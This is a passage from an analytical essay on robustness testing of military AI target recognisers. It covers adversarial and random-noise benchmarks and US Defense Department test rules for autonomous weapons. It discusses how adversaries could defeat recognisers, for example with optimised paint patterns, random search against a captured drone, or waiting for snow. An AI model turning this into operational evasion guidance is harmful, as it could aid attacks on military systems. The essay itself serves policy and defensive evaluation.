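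Another of their tests used unaltered photographs that one network had got wrong. Less accurate networks did little better than chance on these photographs, but among more accurate ones, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight extra points on them. If an enemy collects camera angles that defeat one version of a recogniser, many of those angles may therefore stop working against a better version, though he can repeat the search against that version.

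### Measures between the average and the worst case

Random tests can miss rare failures, while worst-case tests weight all failures equally, no matter how hard they are to find. Researchers have proposed measures between the two, each corresponding to a different kind of enemy.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a scale with a setting $q$. Let $L(g)$ be the penalty when somebody makes change $g$, and let $r$ be the distribution from which random changes come. The measure is

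$$\|L\|_q = \left(\mathbb{E}_{g \sim r}\left[L(g)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Raising the penalties to a higher power makes the worst changes count for more, and as $q$ grows without limit the result approaches the largest penalty. The figures below are for the 20 coverings that enemy crews might use, 19 with a miss rate of 7.35% and one with a miss rate of 60%.

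| $q$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 10% | 15% | 28% | 44% | 60% |

$q$ can also be read as the number of rounds for which an improvising adversary, like the crews, copies what works. When each crew copied a surviving truck and the defender destroyed every truck he recognised, the miss rates over four rounds were 10%, 23%, 48% and 58%. Their geometric mean is 28%, the same as the figure for $q = 4$. The match is exact for any number of rounds, because each round multiplies a covering's share by its miss rate. The measure therefore gives the adversary's typical success over $q$ rounds, which is much lower than his success in the last round.

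Random sampling underestimates the measure when $q$ is large, because most of its trials test harmless changes. Rice and colleagues instead start with random changes and gradually favour those with high penalties, much as the crews do. This works well if failures are common enough to find by chance or if nearby changes partly succeed, but fails otherwise. For the linear recogniser, fewer than one in $10^{500}$ random changes of two grey levels per pixel caused a miss. If only outright misses count, the measure is still below 0.001% at $q = 100$, although an optimising adversary can immediately find a change that causes one.

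Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that nobody can easily say what a given $q$ means for a classifier's robustness. They propose a tolerance $\rho$ instead. A classifier passes on an image if at most a fraction $\rho$ of random permitted changes make it wrong, and its failure rate is the share of images on which it does not pass:

$$M_\rho = \mathbb{P}_x\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim r}\left[\ell(x+\delta) = 1\right] > \rho\,\right]$$

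If $\rho$ is 1%, testers can establish with 95% confidence that a classifier passes on one image by adding a random change to each of 299 copies of it and finding no errors.

Robey and colleagues train for this property by minimising the average loss over the worst changes to each image, the same kind of tail average as the one for the worst 15% of encounters. On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels in each pixel. Their network passed at $\rho = 1\%$ on 88.55% of test images, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training and 82.32% for standard adversarial training. It also kept nearly all of its accuracy on unaltered images. But under an attack within the same limits, it classified only 0.71% of images correctly, compared with 47.07% for the adversarially trained network.

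The tolerance $\rho$ suits dust, sensor noise and an enemy who makes one random change without knowing whether it worked. It does not cover an enemy who can find the changes that cause a miss, which he may be able to do just by trying changes at random. If 1% of random changes cause a miss and he tries 100 of them against a captured drone, he has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

In high dimensions, ignoring even 1% of changes gives up most of the protection. The linear recogniser would pass at $\rho = 1\%$ with random changes of up to 43 grey levels per pixel, but an aligned change of one grey level defeats it. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for a simple two-class problem. As the number of pixels grows, the loss of ordinary accuracy approaches zero for any tolerance above zero, but not at zero tolerance. They present this as an advantage of their method, and for random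 disturbances it is, but the loss is small because the classifier no longer has to withstand the changes an optimising adversary would choose.

### A larger comparison from 2025

If adversarial training also protects against random changes, developers may not need a separate method for them. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 229 models, seven public image collections and ten network architectures. It compared ordinary training, six kinds of adversarial training, several methods aimed at random changes, and a hybrid that uses attacks to find whole regions of failure.

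The table gives some of their results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The third column is the share of initially correct images on which the network passes at $\rho = 1\%$, with changes of up to about 8 grey levels per pixel. The last column is the share of all images on which it passes, found by multiplying the third column by the accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training | Right on unaltered images | Right under AutoAttack | Passes, of images initially right | Passes, of all images |
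|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | About 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Method of Robey and colleagues | 89.9% | About 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes "for free", while methods aimed at random changes keep more accuracy on ordinary inputs but give almost no protection against strong attacks. The first finding confirms, on many more models, what Ford's team found with noise in 2019. Zhang and colleagues also cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

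The last two columns show how much that conclusion depends on which images the testers count. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that a network misclassifies before any noise is added, and think the earlier work may have been wrong to include them. That makes sense for isolating the effect of random changes. But a customer needs the share of all images, because a truck that the recogniser misses without noise still gets past. By that measure, simple noise training ranks first and standard adversarial training ranks last.

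The order changes again with stronger noise. When the random changes reached about 31 grey levels per pixel, the adversarially trained network classified about 80% of all images correctly, compared with 66% for noise training and 45% for ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore did carry over to noise four times as strong as in the previous comparison, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 points.

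The results for the method from 2022 also show that a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. That network classified 33% of images correctly under one common attack but none under another. The 83.2% in the last column is well below the 88.55% that the method's inventors reported, partly because the new version was less accurate on unaltered images. A buyer can't assume that another team using a training method will match its published robustness.

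*PRBench* uses seven collections of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs, and its random changes are small adjustments to pixel values, so it does not test battlefield conditions. It also does not test natural shift, so it neither confirms nor overturns the weak correlations that Taori's team reported in 2020.

### Missing evidence for military sensors

None of these comparisons between noise, attacks and natural shift used radar or infrared images. The satellite experiment is the nearest to military imagery, but it compared dates and regions and did not include attacks. The ATRNet-STAR results cover changes of terrain, angle and radar settings, also without attacks. A correlation measured on photographs may therefore not hold for a radar recogniser.

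Manufacturers could investigate this for their own recogniser by training ten versions in different ways, putting each through the tests for weather, coverings and attacks, and checking whether the versions that do well in one test also do well in the others, after allowing for ordinary accuracy as Taori's team did. With only ten versions, an observed correlation of 0.24 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.76, and an observed 0.9 with anything from 0.62 to 0.98. A correlation as strong as 0.9 would help developers decide which versions to put through four weeks of specialist attacks. They could not infer the chosen version's miss rate from it, because all the versions can do far worse in one test than in another and still rank in the same order.

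## What official test rules require

Separate trials for weather, chosen conditions, coverings and optimised patterns are expensive. In the United States, two Department of Defense documents do the most to determine whether these trials are required. Directive 3000.09 sets policy for weapons with autonomous functions, and Manual 5000.101 sets procedures for operational tests of systems that use AI. Neither document sorts threats into the four grades, and some clauses don't make clear which grades they cover.

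### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapons that select targets themselves and to weapons that help an operator select them. It would cover the invented recogniser on an armed drone but not the same software on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, even if a gun crew later fired at the trucks it found. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

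The main clause on testing in the 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The 2023 version requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

The new verb is closer to what a test can show, because no trial of practical length could ensure that a weapon works. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient" with a number, so a programme could run 29 trials or 2,995 and call either sufficient. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of reliability, but doesn't state any.

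The change of verb may also mean little. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a copy of the department's announcement, describes the core of the directive as unchanged. The directive's section on testing also still begins with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries.

The directive does not define "realistic and practicable" countermeasures. The same clause requires weapons to work in realistic operational environments, which covers natural shift even though it is not a countermeasure. Improvised coverings clearly count as countermeasures. The word "adaptive" suggests that testers should also consider crews who copy whatever worked last time, so a trial of one fixed covering would not be enough.

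Waiting for fog is realistic and practicable, as Russian columns have shown. It is less clearly a countermeasure, because the driver does nothing to the truck or the sensor. Other clauses refer more broadly to "possible adversary actions", which would include choosing to drive in fog.

Whether the rules cover an optimised input depends on what the enemy has to control to produce it. To change every pixel of a drone's image by one grey level, he would have to break into its electronics, which is a problem for cybersecurity tests. But he could paint a truck with a pattern optimised on a substitute model. A reasonable reading of the rules therefore includes the paint and excludes most of the small pixel changes that researchers use in attacks and certificates. Officials could still misjudge what to include, because they have to decide before they see what the enemy will do. For example, a list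 of practicable countermeasures written in 2022 might well have omitted tyres on bombers.

A separate clause, without that limit, requires the military departments to design weapons that use AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers have a weaker duty, which is to confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the requirements for a recogniser don't cover optimised patterns, it can pass without being tested against one.

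### Which failures the directive counts

The directive defines failure broadly, with causes that include jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures or actions, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so all four grades can cause a failure. But under this definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The Federation of American Scientists described the 2012 directive as having the same purpose.

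A recogniser that misses every truck in snow causes no unintended engagements, so the rules on minimising failures apply mainly to false alarms and misidentified objects. Any limit on the miss rate has to come from the general requirement that the weapon function as anticipated. A recogniser with a 50% miss rate in snow meets that requirement there if the manufacturer has told everyone to expect that rate.

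Test results can become outdated, so the directive requires a new review of an autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved if its algorithms, intended environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. A move from desert to city or a new type of camouflage might qualify, but few people would call a review for each new paint pattern. For changes that fast, the safeguard is a separate requirement that testers confirm developers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data.

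Many recognisers would never go through the senior review. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need. Testing is a separate requirement and still applies in both cases.

### What testers must do under Manual 5000.101

Operational tests check whether a system works in realistic conditions, while live-fire tests check how well it survives attack and how much damage it does. Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), adapts both to AI. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as the invented recogniser did. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature.

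That boundary may be hard to apply to newer recognisers. SARATR-X-v2 learned mostly from unlabelled radar images, and the runway munitions finder used a vision-language model. A programme office could argue that either is an advanced type and therefore exempt.

The manual is clearest on natural change. Testers must keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must represent operational conditions and include "out-of-distribution" samples, meaning examples unlike those in training, to show how well the model performs when conditions change. These samples may be synthetic.

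The manual doesn't say how many such examples are enough, and it doesn't require a separate score for them. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test images come from the invented recogniser's usual mix, where it misses 7.35% of vehicles, and 50 come from a new region, where it misses half. The overall miss rate is 9.5%, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the recogniser did much worse in the new region.

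Testers must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual gives two kinds of measure as examples. One compares the test data with the training data, which would reveal a test made up of near-duplicates of training examples. The other compares the test data with the operational environment, including which combinations of features are present, as in combinatorial coverage.

Both measures help with natural shift, but the second assumes that testers can describe the environment in advance. If 2% of the invented recogniser's encounters happen in snow, a test set with 2% snow matches the environment. If an enemy waits for snow, every encounter happens in snow, and the test set becomes a poor match even though it scored well when the testers chose it.

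The live-fire rules require tests to include "counter-AI techniques", data poisoning (tampering with the data that developers use), interrogation, evasion and extraction. The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it malfunctions or gives inaccurate results. This covers a crew that hides something under a tarpaulin as well as a programmer who uses a copy of the model to craft inputs. Interrogation means querying a system for information, which an enemy who had been improvising could use to optimise attacks against it.

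The manual does not set the attacker's time, skill or allowed changes to the input, so a short test with a weak attack would satisfy its wording. It does help testers who want to run a stronger test, because they are to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the model's design and trained parameters, which a gradient attack requires. The manual also mentions fuzz testing, which feeds random and unexpected inputs to a program. This can expose crashes and gross errors but, like other random trials, it cannot replace a deliberate search for inputs that fool the classifier.

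Another weakness is that the rules require live-fire tests to include evasion but make adversarial attacks optional when the AI model is tested by itself. The evasion results may therefore appear in a survivability report, while a commander reads the accuracy figure in an effectiveness report.

### The enemy who only waits

The table shows the closest provision for each grade.

| Grade | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
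|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Realistic environments, and monitoring after fielding | Out-of-distribution samples, and detection of drift in the data |
| Opportunistic adversary | Broad terms such as "possible adversary actions" | No clause names him; testers must gather evidence across the full operational space |
| Improvising adversary | Realistic and practicable countermeasures | Evasion, in live-fire tests |
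| Optimising adversary | Design must resist adversarial attacks | Evasion and interrogation, in live-fire tests |

The requirement to gather evidence across the full operational space fits the case of a driver who waits for snow better than "evasion" does, because it should at least lead to trials in snow. A lawyer might stretch "evasion" to include him, since he acts deliberately and hopes for an inaccurate result, but he does not manipulate the recogniser, and the image of his truck is genuine.

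Following the manual would not necessarily lead to a useful claim. Testers could run trials in all six rows of the invented recogniser's table, combine the results using the expected mix and report a reliability of 92.65%. Their data would also show a 50% miss rate in snow, but the manual does not require them to calculate how reliability would change if the enemy moved there. Its standard measures are accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real targets found, or one minus the miss rate), all of which are averages over a dataset.

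The most promising place for the missing figures is the model card, a short document that must accompany the test plan and describe the model's limitations. According to the glossary, these cards give results in a variety of relevant conditions. A card with the full table would let a commander find the worst case. Requiring testers to state the worst row next to the average would be more dependable, and it would need no extra trials if every row already has enough.

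### Guidance and research

Two guidebooks from 2025 support earlier tests, while developers can still change the design. One is the guidebook on AI-enabled systems that describes the four test outcomes and the useless predictor of terrorist attacks. The other is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which describes itself as "not a directive". This second guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not apply to a recogniser that only shows labelled images to an analyst.

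The guidebook recommends adversarial testing and a combination of outlier search and boundary testing. Boundary tests look for the conditions at which performance changes sharply. Of the methods in these documents, they come closest to searching for the conditions an enemy would wait for. The guidebook also warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. This matters because testers under Directive 3000.09 compare the AI with its design requirements, and a vague requirement to be "robust" gives them nothing to measure.

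The National Academies' 2023 report, written for the Air Force, is also advice, but its point about representative data supports the manual's requirement for an independent test set.

Such guidance is of limited use without people who can carry out the attacks. DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a red team that others can copy, able to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems using physical, electronic and software methods. These would cover both improvised and optimised inputs. SABER is a research programme, so it doesn't set a standard that weapons must pass. Its red teams will also need stated limits, as any red team does.

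Britain's equivalent policy is Joint Service Publication 936. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the standard in version 1.1 (13 November 2024) as "appropriate human oversight". An analyst who checks alarms can reject false ones, but a missed truck produces no alarm to check. A rule about oversight therefore cannot replace a limit on the miss rate in any of the four grades.

### Rules in force in December 2026

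The American rules are due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to a dispute in Washington over whether the safeguards on military AI are adequate.

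The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order on AI vendors implied a reassessment of previous restraints, so the new version may be looser. The memorandum is mixed evidence on this, because it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" but also calls for rigorous testing.

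Its definitions suggest what a new directive might require. Reliability has its usual engineering meaning. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions, which goes further than a claim limited to an operating envelope. But the definition doesn't specify the level or the circumstances, and a recogniser that works in a sandstorm could still fail when someone paints the target.

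Manual 5000.101 may change too, because the memorandum requires the Pentagon and other agencies to align all relevant policies with it. It also gave officials until early October to submit standard methods of testing AI for national security. These methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see which attacks they include.

Under the directive, the office responsible for operational testing approves the operational test plans of major weapon programmes, and under the manual it reviews requests to depart from the rules. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The cut left these requirements in place, but fewer people remain to notice when a test of evasion is too weak to be informative.

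Responsibility for testing drones may also move. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. A Senate bill would go further and give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, though it was unclear in October whether Congress would adopt that provision.

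Units that both test and use drones would learn quickly when enemy crews change their coverings. They would also be under pressure to get drones into service, which is a good reason for someone else to hold the secret test set.

### Whether demanding tests do more harm than good

Hegseth made the clearest official case against slow approval in a memorandum on drone defences that he signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and officials will grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The memorandum does not specifically address classifiers, but its argument applies to them.

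Suppose a rule required the invented recogniser to meet a floor of 0.90 with each of 20 coverings in each of six conditions. Running 61 trials for each of the 120 combinations, with two failures allowed in each set, would take 7,320 trials. A recogniser that was 99% reliable in every combination would still have only about a 6% chance of passing. A requirement to resist optimised inputs could also make a recogniser worse at its ordinary work. Adversarial training, for example, lowered one network's accuracy in fog. If the enemy never used such inputs, the army would have given up accuracy for protection it didn't need.

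Critics of relying on averages reply that a commander plans around the figure he is given. If he believes the recogniser finds 93% of trucks, he may leave a road unguarded on a snowy night. The directive supports this objection. It requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and operators to understand a weapon's limitations, including those that result from enemy action, and a single percentage is not enough for either.

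The harm from fielding a recogniser early depends on how soon its users notice a problem. In the earlier example, crews copied the coverings of surviving trucks, and over four rounds the miss rate rose from 10% to 23%, then 48%, then 58%. Suppose human analysts working without the recogniser would miss 30% of trucks, and 100 trucks pass in each round.

| Policy | Trucks missed over four rounds |
|---|---|
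| Wait for more tests and use only analysts | 120 |
| Field the recogniser and keep using it | 139 |
| Field it and return to analysts after the second round | 93 |

Early fielding gives the best result here, but only if someone measures the miss rate in service and the unit still has enough analysts to go back to relying on them. If nobody measures the miss rate, early fielding gives the worst result. The table leaves out attacks on the wrong people or objects, and missing fewer trucks later does not make up for those attacks. The case for early fielding is therefore stronger for a recogniser that alerts an analyst than for one that fires.

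The two sides disagree more about pass marks than about disclosure. Testers can measure a recogniser in snow, on targets under tarpaulins and against a gradient attack, and give commanders every result, even if no rule blocks a system that scores poorly. Officials could then approve the system for clear weather only, or for eight weeks. Hegseth's memorandum allows such conditional and time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems, and they suit performance claims that hold only until the enemy repaints its equipment.

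Another of its principles requires officials to use existing test results from another service to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. This needs more care with classifiers, because two units can face the same trucks in different weather. The second unit should reuse the first unit's table of results by condition, reweighted for its own mix of conditions, rather than the overall percentage.
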